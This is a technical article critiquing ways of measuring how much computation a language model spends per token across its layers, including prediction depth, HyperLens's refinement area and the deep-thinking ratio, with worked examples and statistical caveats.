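3. Take the most common label among those 30.

An image's prediction depth is the first layer where the probe and all later probes agree with the network's final label. If every probe agrees, including the one on the raw input, the depth is 0.

Baldock and colleagues also considered training a linear classifier at each layer. But in VGG16, such a classifier could separate all the training images after the first convolution, so every image would have looked easy. A nearest-neighbour probe has no weights to train, so it gives the right label only once the network has placed images of the same class close together.

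The resulting depths matched intuition fairly well. Clothing images had the lowest average depth, and photographs from 100 classes had the highest. Images with a high depth in one network tended to have a high depth in others, especially if both networks were convolutional.

Depth was also related to how stable a prediction was. The researchers trained 250 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture, each on a random 90 percent of the training images, and compared how they classified the rest. The networks mostly agreed on images with low depth and often disagreed on images with high depth. But agreement didn't guarantee a correct label. The networks could classify birds in flight against a blue sky as airplanes early and consistently.

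In VGG16, depth had a correlation of −0.70 with the logarithm of the output margin, which is the gap between the two highest scores. Its correlation with the logarithm of the input margin, the smallest change to the image that would change its label, was −0.69. Images that the network classified late therefore usually had small margins.

One experiment suggests that depth reflects how a network was trained as well as how hard the image is. Baldock and colleagues trained VGG16 to tell horses from deer, using very small training steps and a loss that doesn't reward confidence beyond a correct answer. The average output margin was about 0.0002, compared with 16 after standard training, and the network separated the two classes only in its last layers, even though the photographs were no harder. But this network was also less accurate (69.5 percent against 87.6 percent), which confounds the comparison.

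Late settling doesn't always reflect useful work, because later layers can also spoil a good answer. Some images, such as those of ostriches, had a high depth when the network hadn't been trained on them but a low one when it had. On the 100 clearest cases, ResNet18 was right 25 percent of the time, while a probe at layer 4 was right 98 percent. Finding these images required their labels, so the result doesn't offer a simple way to improve a classifier on new images.

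Baldock and colleagues expected their findings to hold beyond images but left this for others to test. Belrose and colleagues confirmed the link between depth and late learning in Pythia 12B. Using the tuned lens, they found a positive correlation on all 11 tasks, ranging from 0.156 to 0.660.

### Two tokens that change places

An invented example shows how much the two choices matter. A model has six layers and a vocabulary of three words, x, y and z. It predicts two tokens, A and B, and its final layer gives the same distribution for both.

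| Layer | Token A: x, y, z | A's JSD to final (bits) | Token B: x, y, z | B's JSD to final (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05, 0.9, 0.05 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.05, 0.9, 0.05 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.7, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0 | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0 |

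For token A, the model favours x from the start and slowly becomes more confident. For token B, it is confident in y for three layers and then changes to x. The measures give these values:

| Measure | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Area above the leading word's probability | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Sum of the entropies (bits) | 7.1 | 5.1 |
| Area above the final word's probability | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Prediction depth | 1 | 5 |
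| Reversals of the leading word | 0 | 1 |
| Settling depth, threshold 0.5 bits | 1 | 4 |
| Settling depth, threshold 0.5 nats | 1 | 1 |

Token A took more effort as measured by the area above the leading word's probability, but token B took more as measured by prediction depth. The measures disagree mainly because the leading word's probability doesn't depend on which word is leading. Token B's area is small because the model is confident in y early on, even though y later loses the lead. If we instead use the area above the probability of x, token A stays at 2.1 and token B rises from 1.2 to 3.9, so this change alone reverses the order.

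We can't tell from the arithmetic which order is right. Token B may have taken more work because the model had to overturn a confident guess. But perhaps y was only a default, and one piece of information arriving at layer 4 was enough to replace it.

Both patterns occur in real models. *Darkness Visible* (2026) gives examples from a 12-layer model, with layers numbered 0 to 11. After "Abraham", the model predicts "Lincoln" from layer 0 onward, though the last layer slightly lowers its probability. In another example, "moon" becomes more likely than "planet" only at layer 10.

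A token can settle at a layer where the top word differs from the final one, because two distributions can be fairly close and still have different words on top. With a threshold of 0.5 bits, token B settles at layer 4, where y is still ahead by 0.6 to 0.3. Settling depth also depends on whether the threshold is in bits or nats. Token B's distance from the final distribution is 0.39 nats at layer 1 and never exceeds 0.46 nats, so with a threshold of 0.5 nats it settles at layer 1, where y has a probability of 0.8.

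Chen and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5, but their formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm. They presumably worked in bits, because they also tried a threshold of 0.75 and accuracy still rose with the DTR. In nats, 0.75 is above the maximum possible JSD, so every token would have settled at layer 1 and the DTR would have been zero for every response.

It also matters whether a token has to stay within the threshold. At 0.6 bits, token B is close enough at layer 1, too far away at layers 2 and 3, and close enough again from layer 4. Chen and colleagues count the first crossing, which gives layer 1. A rule like the one for prediction depth would give layer 4. Figures in *Darkness Visible* suggest that such reversals are fairly common. With the tuned lens, the right word ranked first at some point up to layer 8 for 34.3 percent of about 205,000 tokens, but at layer 8 itself for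 only 29.7 percent. So at least 13 percent of the tokens that had reached the right word had lost it again by layer 8.

Where the steepest rise falls depends on whether we measure the probability or its logarithm. For token B, the probability of x rises most between layers 4 and 5, from 0.3 to 0.7, but its logarithm rises most between layers 3 and 4, where the probability grows sixfold.

The choice of distance also changes results on real models. Chen and colleagues sorted GPT-OSS-120B's answers to competition mathematics problems into five groups by DTR and correlated each group's DTR with its accuracy. They repeated this with KL divergence and with cosine distance, which compares the middle and final vectors directly, without a readout.

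| Distance used for the DTR | Correlation with accuracy, AIME 2025 | Correlation with accuracy, HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.869 | 0.895 |
| KL divergence | −0.698 | 0.409 |
| Cosine distance | 0.633 | 0.172 |

With only five groups, the exact values mean little, but a change of sign is hard to ignore. Chen and colleagues suggest that the KL divergence can become artificially small when early predictions are spread over many tokens. This is doubtful, because the divergence from a confident final prediction to one spread evenly over 100,000 tokens is nearly 17 bits. The threshold may be a better explanation, because they seem to have kept it at 0.5 even though the KL divergence is often much larger than the JSD. In the invented example, switching to the KL divergence with the threshold still at 0.5 bits moves token A's settling depth from layer 1 to layer 3 and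 token B's from layer 4 to layer 5.

Chen and colleagues justify using the JSD by its higher correlations. That makes sense if the aim is to pick out answers that are likely to be correct. The correlations are weaker evidence that the JSD measures effort, because a model's effort could be highest on the problems it gets wrong.

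## Measuring effort as the area above the confidence curve

Lu, Fan and Xu built HyperLens to measure effort as an area. They read the model's confidence at every layer, find the layer where it starts to climb, and add up how far each layer from there to the last falls short of full confidence. They call this sum the refinement area, Ω, and treat it as the model's cognitive effort. Ω is small when confidence becomes high soon after the climb begins, and large when it stays low until near the last layer.

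### Running the last layers early

Before applying the output matrix to a middle vector, HyperLens runs the vector through the last m layers of the model, where m is the focal depth. For a model with N layers,

pᵢ = softmax(W · Norm(B_N(… B_{N−m+1}(hᵢ) …))),

where Bₖ stands for everything layer k does to a vector, including the addition to the residual stream. With m = 0, this is the logit lens. Unlike the tuned lens, it needs no training, because the model's own last layers turn the middle vector into something the output matrix can read.

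In a 32-layer model with a focal depth of 5, a vector taken after layer 20 goes to layers 28–32 and skips layers 21–27. A vector taken after layer 27 goes through the same five layers as usual, so the readout there is exactly the model's prediction. A vector taken after layer 30 would go through layers 28, 29 and 30 twice.

The confidence at a layer is the probability that the K most likely tokens have between them, averaged over the T tokens the model generates:

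Cᵢ = (1/T) Σ cᵢ,ₜ.

The leading tokens can differ from layer to layer, so confidence can be high at a layer where the top token is one that later layers replace, as with token B in the earlier example. Confidence also depends on K. For a fair coin toss, it never exceeds one half with K = 1, but with K = 2 it reaches 1 as soon as "heads" and "tails" share all the probability.

### Finding where the climb begins

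Lu and colleagues leave out the early layers, where confidence doesn't yet rise, and find the start of the climb by scanning backwards from the last layer, k:

1. Move back until confidence is more than 0.07 below its final value. The climb ends one layer after that point.
2. From there, keep moving back as long as the average confidence of a layer and the one before it is no higher than that of the next layer, (Cᵢ₋₁ + Cᵢ)/2 ≤ Cᵢ₊₁. The last layer to pass this test is the start, i₀.

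The refinement area is then

Ω = Σ (1 − Cᵢ), with the sum running from i₀ to k.

An invented model with ten layers shows how this works:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The first scan stops at layer 7 because 0.80 is more than 0.07 below 0.90, so the climb ends at layer 8. The second scan goes back as far as layer 3. Layer 2 fails the test because layers 1 and 2 average 0.30, which is higher than layer 3's 0.20. The gaps from layer 3 onwards add up to an Ω of 2.97.

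The published pseudocode has one more step, which also uses a tolerance of 0.07. This step seems intended to move the start forward until confidence has risen by that much, which would be useful because a completely flat stretch also passes the averaging test. But as printed, the step compares layer numbers instead of confidences, so it has no effect. Comparing confidences would move the start in the example to layer 4 and reduce Ω to 2.17.

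Including one more or one fewer layer can therefore change Ω by 0.8, and some of the differences between easy and hard tasks are not much larger than that. Lu and colleagues list one starting layer for each model and focal depth, so the choice of layer doesn't favour hard tasks over easy ones. But it does make Ω hard to compare between models, or between focal depths in the same model.

### The two theorems

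Lu and colleagues also try to prove that confidence must climb in the later layers. Their theorems are about the logit margin g(h), which is a token's lead over its rivals in the scores before softmax, read out with focal depth m. If a layer adds an update Δ to the vector h, they assume the following:

- **Smoothness.** The gradient ∇g, which gives the direction in which the margin rises fastest, changes gradually. Moving the vector by a distance d changes the gradient by at most βd.
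- **Alignment.** From layer i₀ onwards, updates tend to point towards a higher margin: E[∇g(h)·Δ] ≥ μ, with μ > 0.
- **Boundedness.** No update is longer than R, and no token's gain in margin differs from its expected gain by more than b.

Smoothness gives a lower limit on what an update gains:

g(h + Δ) − g(h) ≥ ∇g(h)·Δ − (β/2)‖Δ‖².

The first term on the right is the gain if the slope stayed constant. The second is the most that curvature can take away. With the other two assumptions, each layer's expected gain is at least

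γ = μ − βR²/2,

and Lu and colleagues assume that this is positive. They then apply the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far a sum of bounded random steps can stray from its expected value. This gives the first theorem:

P(the average margin fails to rise from layer i to layer i+1) ≤ exp(−Tγ²/(2b²)).

The second theorem keeps the layer fixed and increases the focal depth from m to m+1. The proof treats the extra layer in the readout as one more update, and the same bound applies to the probability that the average margin fails to rise. Lu and colleagues call this effect "magnification."

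Their plots for four models agree with both theorems. Confidence rises through the later layers, and the curve for a focal depth of 5 lies above the one for 3, which lies above the one for 1. They report the same order on almost all of their eight datasets.

### How much the theorems explain

Most of the first theorem follows directly from the alignment assumption. If each later layer is expected to raise the margin by more than curvature lowers it, the expected margin rises from layer to layer. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality is needed only to show that an average over many tokens stays close to its expected value. The proof doesn't explain why a trained model's updates should be aligned this way.

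Lu and colleagues could reply that other residual networks behave like this. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017) reports a direct measurement on image classifiers, the cosine between the output of each block of layers and the gradient of the loss. The cosine was negative for every block, so each block moved the vector in a direction that reduces the loss. The higher blocks had the most negative cosines. The same measurement would test HyperLens's assumption if it used the gradient of the margin instead of the gradient of the loss. The change is needed because the loss depends on the correct label, while a model can become more confident in a wrong answer.

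The late confidence correction that Joshi and colleagues found in Phi-2 is evidence against alignment, because such updates point towards a lower margin. HyperLens may partly avoid this problem because each of its readings passes through the last layers, so their dampening effect can influence the whole curve instead of appearing as a drop at the end.

The plots are weaker evidence for the first theorem than they seem, because the scan defines i₀ as the start of a climb, so confidence will usually rise after it. A fairer test would choose i₀ on half of the questions and check for a climb on the other half. The climb would probably appear there too, since it began at about the same layer on every dataset for a given model and focal depth. With a focal depth of 1, it began around layer 10 in Llama3-8B and around layer 30 in Qwen2.5-3B.

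A second gap is that the theorems are about the margin, while Ω uses the probability. The average margin can rise while the average probability falls. Suppose a model predicts two tokens, each with only two candidate words, and the word in question leads by a margin of 2 both times, which gives it a probability of 0.88. If the margins change to 10 and −4, the average margin rises from 2 to 3, but the average probability falls from 0.88 to 0.51. Softmax flattens out at the top, so a word that already has a probability of 0.99 gains almost nothing from a larger margin and can't make up for a loss elsewhere.

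The same thing can happen without a negative margin. If the margins change from 2 and 2 to 6 and 0, the average margin again rises to 3, but the average probability of the leading word falls to 0.75. Lu and colleagues could fairly reply that the probabilities in their plots do rise, but then the evidence for the climb comes from the plots, and the theorem adds little. Plotting average margin and average probability together would show whether they ever move in opposite directions in practice.

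The bound is also weak for short texts. Suppose the expected gain γ is 0.1 and individual gains differ from their expected values by at most b = 1. For 1,000 tokens, the probability that the average margin fails to rise at a given layer is at most 0.7 percent. The bound rises to 61 percent for 100 tokens and 99.5 percent for a single token. Lu and colleagues mostly compare averages over whole datasets, where this is not a problem. Anyone who uses Ω to claim that one word took more effort than another needs separate evidence. They could measure Ω for the same word in several paraphrases of a prompt, and check that it varies less between paraphrases than between words.

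### Large steps in the last layers

Boundedness sounds harmless, but R has to cover the largest update in any of the later layers, and γ falls with its square. Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, measured how much each layer turns the vector. Their displacement is

Ψ = (1 − cos θ)/2,

where θ is the angle between the vectors before and after the layer. It is 0 if the direction stays the same and 1 if it reverses. In most middle layers, the displacement was below 0.1. In eight open models, including DeepSeek-7B, which Lu and colleagues also tested, it rose by between 0.07 and 0.28 over the last two layers. The jump grew steadily during training in the Pythia and OLMo models that Shibata and colleagues followed.

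If the last layer's update is large enough, βR²/2 exceeds μ and the theorems guarantee nothing. Lu and colleagues might reply that the vector is also longer in late layers and normalisation makes a long vector less sensitive to a given change, so β should be smaller there. Estimating μ, β and R separately for each layer would show whether γ is positive in the layers where the theorems require it.

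The jump also suggests a simpler explanation for magnification. If the last layer or two do a disproportionate share of converting vectors into output form, almost any vector that passes through them will look more like an output, and the readout's confidence will rise. The size of the gain would then depend on how the model divides work between its layers, regardless of the task.

Shibata and colleagues have trained models that could test this. They trained Llama-style models of 170 million to 3.4 billion parameters with a penalty for large late displacements, and these models did better on standard tasks than the same designs trained without the penalty. Running HyperLens on each pair of models would show whether magnification shrinks when the jump does. If the difference in Ω between easy and hard tasks also shrank on the same tasks, the jump would be partly responsible for that difference.

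### Easy and hard tasks

Lu and colleagues tested eight models: Llama3-8B, DeepSeek-7B, four sizes of Qwen2.5 (0.5, 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters) and two of Qwen3 (0.6 and 4 billion). They compared an easy dataset with a hard one in each of four domains, using 100 samples from every dataset except AIME.

| Domain | Easy dataset | Hard dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Math | MATH, levels 1–2: the easiest problems in a collection from competitions | AIME: an invitational contest for strong school students |
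| Code | CoNaLa: short requests for a piece of Python | APPS: full programming problems |
| Logic | RuleTaker: deductions from rules in plain English | ZebraLogic: grid puzzles with many linked clues |
| General questions | ARC Easy: school science | GPQA: graduate-level science |

They calculated Ω once with the logit lens and once with a focal depth of 1, 3 or 5. That makes 64 comparisons of easy and hard datasets (the paper gives the product as 32). Ω was larger for the hard dataset in nearly all of them, and the exceptions were small and mostly in logic and general questions. For Qwen2.5-7B on code, Ω was 1.78 on the easy dataset and 3.05 on the hard one. The largest difference was 1.1 with the logit lens and 2.0 with a focal depth of at least 1.

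The plain logit lens gives a result in the same direction, so the direction hardly depends on HyperLens. Lu and colleagues base their case for their readout on its larger differences between easy and hard questions. But for each model, they picked whichever of three focal depths maximised that difference. The best of three results will usually beat a single result even if none of the methods is better. If all three focal depths gave no true difference, only independent random errors of typical size s, the largest of the three would still average about 0.85s. The real errors are surely correlated, because the questions are the same, so the advantage is smaller.

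Lu and colleagues ended up with a focal depth of 5 for six of the eight models, 1 for DeepSeek-7B, and 3 for Qwen2.5-3B, so fixing it at 5 from the start might change little. They could test this by choosing the focal depth on half of the questions and reporting the difference on the other half.

The raw size of the difference is a poor yardstick anyway, because Ω has a different scale for each readout. The values for ARC Easy show how different:

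| Model | Ω with the logit lens | Ω with HyperLens | Focal depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 1.00 | 2.99 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 2.39 | 7.23 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.11 | 6.11 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.66 | 2.62 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.52 | 2.13 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.66 | 2.55 | 5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.59 | 2.50 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.68 | 1.86 | 5 |

For the same model and questions, changing the readout raised Ω in four models and lowered it in the other four, by between 1.1 and 5.4. The largest difference between easy and hard questions was only 2.0. A comparison that doesn't depend on the scale would be more informative, such as how often a randomly chosen hard question has a higher Ω than a randomly chosen easy one.

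The values for DeepSeek-7B also conflict with the second theorem. With the logit lens, the gaps to full confidence add up to 2.39 from layer 1 onwards, so they can't add up to more than that from layer 14 onwards. With a focal depth of 1, the gaps from layer 14 onwards add up to 7.23. Adding the last layer to the readout therefore made it less confident, the opposite of what the theorem predicts. The plots that support the theorem compare focal depths of 1, 3 and 5, where this conflict doesn't appear.

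Lu and colleagues note that confidence measured with the logit lens often stays near zero or jumps to one immediately, and they regard such readings as uninformative. The early confidence in DeepSeek-7B is probably meaningless for this reason, but the formula for Ω does not distinguish meaningless confidence from confidence in an answer the model has worked out.

### What else differs between the datasets

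The paired datasets differ in more than difficulty. One CoNaLa task is to "split a string into a list of words and whitespace". One APPS task describes a programming contest in which drinks speed up the contestant, then lists constraints, an input format, an output format and sample data. The APPS prompt is many times longer, and its solution contains different kinds of words. Common words and punctuation tend to reach high confidence sooner than rare names, so a different mix of tokens could change Ω even if the tasks were equally difficult.

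A comparison within one dataset would remove much of this. MATH has five difficulty levels in a common format, so levels 1 and 2 could be the easy set and level 5 the hard set. Researchers could also generate additions of equal length that differ only in the number of carries, and compare Ω on the answer digits alone.

Lu and colleagues report one result that we wouldn't expect if Ω simply tracked difficulty. The curves for easy and hard datasets were furthest apart in math and code and closest in general questions, even though accuracy differed greatly in general questions. Llama3-8B answered 93 percent of ARC Easy correctly but only 37 percent of GPQA. In code, where Ω separated the datasets better, its accuracy fell only from 91 to 70 percent. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern, falling from 94 to 28 percent in general questions and from 87 to 71 percent in code.

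This could be a point in favour of Ω. A model that lacks a fact can fail without much computation, so a measure of the computation needed shouldn't simply follow the error rate. Lu and colleagues argue similarly that the general questions mostly test text comprehension. This fits ARC Easy better than GPQA, whose questions often require several steps of physics or chemistry. Comparing Ω between GPQA questions that need a fact and those that need a derivation would show which reading is right.

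### Readings from a path the model never takes

With a focal depth of 5, the reading after layer 20 of a 32-layer model is the prediction the model makes when it skips layers 21–27. Whether this is a fair way to read layer 20 depends on how well the last five layers process a vector that hasn't passed through the skipped layers.

Some evidence suggests that they still work when layers are skipped. Belrose and colleagues deleted single layers from a transformer and found that only deleting the first made its predictions noticeably worse. *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (2025) proposes a design that skips layers from the middle outwards, on the grounds that the middle layers are more redundant. HyperLens also drops the middle layers and keeps the last ones. But the proposed design learns which tokens can skip layers, while HyperLens skips them for every token in a model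 that wasn't trained for it.

The most relevant experiments are in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, where Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) skipped, reordered and repeated layers in Llama2-7B without retraining it. Performance fell gradually as they skipped more of the middle layers. These layers seemed to share a format, since one could use a vector produced by another several layers away. Performance fell fastest on ARC and on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. When the researchers ran middle layers in parallel instead of one after another, the model still set up the right calculations for one GSM8K problem but got the arithmetic wrong, giving 50.50 for 3 times 16.50.

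Part of the difference HyperLens finds between easy and hard math may therefore come from the damage done by shortening the model. If shortening harms the model's calculations more than its prose, and the damaged model is less confident, Ω will be higher for calculations. Lu and colleagues could accept this and argue that it supports their measure, because a calculation that suffers more when layers 21–27 are missing depended more on those layers, and dependence on more layers is close to what people mean by effort.

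This is probably the best defence of the measure, but it supports a different score, based on whether the shortened model makes the same prediction as the full one. Confidence is a poor substitute for that agreement. If the reading after layer 20 already matches the final prediction, 20 layers plus the last five were enough to produce it, however unsure the shortened model was. If the shortened model is confident in a different word, the missing layers mattered, but Ω counts that confidence as low effort. The area could be calculated from agreement instead of confidence without a new readout.

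The reply doesn't work for late vectors that pass through some layers twice. The reading after layer 27 already equals the model's own prediction, so later readings measure the effect of repeating layers rather than progress towards that prediction. Sun and colleagues found that repeating layers can do more harm than skipping them. When they replaced the middle layers with copies of the centre layer, performance collapsed faster than in any of their other experiments, because the repeated layer pushed the vector away from the range of inputs the other layers normally receive. They repeated a middle layer many times, so a second pass through the last few layers may do less damage. The second theorem doesn't cover these readings, since its proof covers only layers after the vector's own. Ending the sum at layer N−m would avoid the problem.

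Lu and colleagues also examined the words their readout produces when a model is asked to name the most popular neural network architecture and explain why. In Qwen2.5-7B, the logit lens gave intelligible words only at the final layer. Their readout, with a focal depth of 5, gave phrases such as "i am not sure" and "i want to know" in the middle layers, which they interpret as a thinking phase before the model settles on an answer. In Llama3-8B, the readout showed the names of three architectures, "CNN", "RNN" and "LSTM", well before the last layer.

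The names of the architectures are good evidence that the middle vectors contain something about the question. The phrases about being unsure are weaker evidence, because five layers of a language model can produce fluent text from very little information. Readers could test where these phrases come from by giving the last five layers an average vector, or one from an unrelated prompt. If "i am not sure" appeared again, it would come from the last layers and wouldn't be evidence of what the model was doing with the question.

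### Fine-tuning and the change from an average to a total

Lu and colleagues then used Ω to explain why extra training can make a model worse. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on example answers, adjusting all the parameters. The training sets were GSM8K for math, MBPP for code, bAbI for logic and OpenBookQA for general questions, and their difficulty lay between that of the easy and hard test sets. Accuracy fell almost everywhere, including on the easy tasks:

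| Easy dataset | Llama3-8B, before and after | Qwen2.5-7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, levels 1–2 | 52% → 24% | 69% → 55% |
| CoNaLa | 91% → 73% | 87% → 81% |
| RuleTaker | 57% → 54% | 71% → 44% |
| ARC Easy | 93% → 82% | 94% → 96% |

On APPS, Llama3-8B fell from 70 to 59 percent and Qwen2.5-7B from 71 to 63 percent. After fine-tuning, confidence mostly rose at earlier layers, and Ω usually fell. Lu and colleagues call this "blind confidence" and conclude that the models skip a low-confidence phase they need to solve the problem.

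In Qwen2.5-7B, however, Ω rose for math and code while accuracy fell. Lu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model wrote much less text around its calculations. Since Ω is an average per token, leaving out easy words raises it. When asked for the value of (26² − 24² − 10)² − 10², the original model reached 8,000 in five headed steps with explanations, and the fine-tuned model reached the same answer in two lines of formulas.

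Suppose an answer has 80 connecting words with an Ω of 1 each and 20 calculation tokens with an Ω of 5 each. The average is 1.8 and the total is 180. If the model drops 70 of the connecting words, the average rises to about 3.7 and the total falls to 110, even though Ω is unchanged for every remaining token. Similarly, when easy and hard datasets are compared, a higher average may only mean that the answers contain fewer connecting words.

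Lu and colleagues responded by adding up Ω over all the tokens of an answer, and this total fell sharply after fine-tuning in every case. With a fixed starting layer, the total is the average Ω per token multiplied by the number of tokens, so it grows in proportion to the answer's length. In one comparison, it fell from 1,835 to 8.5 in Llama3-8B and from 2,439 to 6 in Qwen2.5-7B. On ARC Easy, these models averaged about 3 and 2 per token before fine-tuning. At those averages, the answers would have been several hundred tokens or longer before fine-tuning and about three tokens afterwards. Counting tokens would therefore have shown almost the same change without any layer-by-layer measurement.

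The total is a reasonable measure, because a model that writes more tokens does more computation, and a model that no longer writes out its steps may well fail for that reason. But this explanation depends on the length of the answer, and Lu and colleagues introduced the total only after the average had moved in the wrong direction in two domains. If they prefer the total, they should also use it to compare easy and hard tasks, where longer answers to hard problems would raise it regardless of what happens inside the layers.

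Researchers could separate the two effects by giving both versions of a model the same text, such as an answer written by the original, and measuring Ω for every token. Since the length and wording would be identical, any difference in Ω would come from the layers. To test whether the missing steps caused the drop in accuracy, they could have the fine-tuned model continue from the original model's written steps. If its accuracy recovered while its confidence still rose early, the missing steps would explain the drop better than the early confidence does.

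## Counting the tokens whose prediction settles late

The deep-thinking ratio (DTR) is the share of an answer's tokens whose prediction settles late in the network, rather than a sum of confidence. Chen and colleagues propose it both as a measure of how hard a model thinks and as a way to pick the best of several answers. It seems to be of some use for picking answers, but the same experiments make it doubtful that it measures effort.

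### From distributions to a share

For every token the model writes, the calculation has four steps:

1. Apply the logit lens after each layer to get a distribution over the next token.
2. Measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each layer's distribution and the last layer's.
3. Find the first layer where this distance is at most 0.5. This is the token's settling depth.
4. Count the token as "deep-thinking" if its settling depth lies in roughly the last 15 percent of the layers.

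With L layers, T tokens and a distance D(t, ℓ) for token t at layer ℓ, this gives

c(t) = min{ℓ : D(t, ℓ) ≤ 0.5},

DTR = (number of tokens with c(t) ≥ 0.85·L) / T,

where 0.85·L is rounded up to a whole layer. GPT-OSS-120B has 36 layers, so a token counts if it settles at layer 31 or later. In GPT-OSS-20B, which has 24 layers, it has to settle in the last four.

The threshold of 0.5 is more lenient than it seems. If the model ends up certain of one word, a middle layer is within 0.5 of the final distribution once it gives that word a probability of 29 percent. This assumes the distance is in bits, as it presumably is. In nats, 12 percent would be enough.

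Chen and colleagues' formula uses the smallest distance reached so far instead of the current one. This doesn't change which layer counts as the settling layer, although they say it enforces a strict notion of settling. Both distances first drop to 0.5 at the same layer, and that layer counts even if the prediction later moves away again.

A rule that required predictions to stay settled would probably give a much higher count. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* applies such a rule to the top word and reports that the median token in GPT-OSS-20B settled at layer 21 of 24. At least half of the tokens therefore settled in the layers that DTR counts as deep. The DTR is only 13.9 and 19.0 percent in the two GPT-OSS-120B answers that Chen and colleagues print. The models and prompts also differ, so the rule may not explain the whole gap.

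It is also unclear whether the readout normalises the middle layers' vectors before multiplying them by the output matrix. The printed formula shows no normalisation at any layer, but it may leave out a step that the code performs. The last layer must include normalisation, since the model samples its tokens from that layer's distribution. If the middle layers lack it, their shorter vectors would give scores that are closer together, and so flatter distributions. Some tokens would then settle late only because their vectors take many layers to grow.

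### Five averages per correlation

Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants: GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, each at low, medium and high reasoning levels, plus Qwen3-30B-Thinking and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from AIME 2024 and 2025, HMMT 2025 (a mathematics tournament for school students) and the "Diamond" subset of GPQA. Each model answered every question 25 times.

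For each model and benchmark, they correlated DTR with accuracy over five equal groups of answers, as in their comparison of distances. They did the same with several simpler measures. One was negative answer length, so that shorter answers score higher. Another was self-certainty, the average distance between the model's final distribution and one that gives every token the same probability.

| Measure | Mean correlation with accuracy | Negative correlations (of 32) | Mean without GPT-OSS-120B at low |
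|---|---|---|---|
| DTR | 0.687 | 2 | 0.68 |
| Self-certainty | 0.605 | 3 | 0.57 |
| Reversed length | 0.594 | 3 | 0.75 |

DTR has the highest mean correlation, but its lead is modest. Its correlation was higher than that of reversed length in 20 of the 32 cases and lower in 12, with the same split against self-certainty. In their plain-language summary for the ICML conference, Chen and colleagues describe DTR as far more reliable than output length. That holds if longer answers are assumed to be better, since length had a mean correlation of −0.594. DTR's lead over reversed length, which favors shorter answers, depends on one model variant, GPT-OSS-120B at its low setting. This is the only variant for which longer answers were ever more accurate, and without it reversed length does better than DTR.

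It would be wrong to drop a variant after seeing the results, and it counts in DTR's favour that its correlation stayed positive where the correlation for reversed length did not. But DTR's correlation was also negative in some cases. On AIME 2024, it was −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking and −0.192 for GPT-OSS-20B at medium reasoning effort.

All these correlations overstate how well DTR predicts whether a single answer is right, because averaging over a group removes most of the variation between answers. If accuracy in the five groups is 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90 percent, the averages lie on a straight line and their correlation with the group number is 1. But 70 percent of the answers in the lowest group are right and 10 percent of those in the highest are wrong, so across single answers the correlation between group number and correctness is only 0.18.

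Researchers often use AUROC to measure how well a score separates individual correct answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5. In the invented example, the AUROC is 0.625.

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports correlations of 0.197 to 0.367 between accuracy and TokenProbe, a measure based on the model's confidence in its tokens. These appear to be correlations across single responses, so the link could be as strong as the one Chen and colleagues found, even though their correlation of 0.687 is much higher.

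A strong correlation over only five points can also arise by chance. By the usual test, it is significant at the 5 percent level only if it exceeds about 0.88, and 12 of the 32 DTR values do. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium on HMMT, Chen and colleagues report 0.941 in their main results and 0.895 in an appendix. Still, 30 of the 32 correlations are positive, which would be very unlikely by chance alone, even though many of them share models or questions. DTR and accuracy are therefore probably related, but explaining why is harder.

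### Easy questions and short answers

Each of the five groups mixes answers to different questions. Suppose a model solves the easy problems with a few lines of algebra and fails the hard ones after thousands of words of prose reconsidering its work. If symbols and digits tend to settle later than ordinary prose, as they do in Chen and colleagues' illustration, the answers to the easy problems will have a higher DTR. DTR would then correlate with accuracy even if it were no higher for right answers than for wrong ones to the same question. It would also give easy problems the higher effort score, when a measure of effort should give them the lower one.

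Chen and colleagues print two answers to the same AIME problem, about a rectangle inside a circle. The correct answer has 3,725 tokens and a DTR of 19.0 percent. The wrong one has 27,724 tokens and a DTR of 13.9 percent, and it ends with the model giving up and guessing. About 710 tokens settled late in the correct answer and about 3,850 in the wrong one. If each late-settling token marks a piece of hard thinking, the model did more than five times as much hard thinking in the wrong answer.

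As with the refinement area, one answer can have a lower average than another but a higher total. It is reasonable to measure how intensely a model thinks rather than how much, and Chen and colleagues could say that this is their aim. But the wrong answer's lower DTR may only show that the model added more easy words to its thinking.

This makes length the most important variable to control for. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that length alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics. It also shows that another signal can predict correctness because it is correlated with length. The number of hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's answers predicted correctness on MATH-500 with an AUROC of 0.807. After the researchers removed the part of the count that length could explain, the AUROC fell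 to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing.

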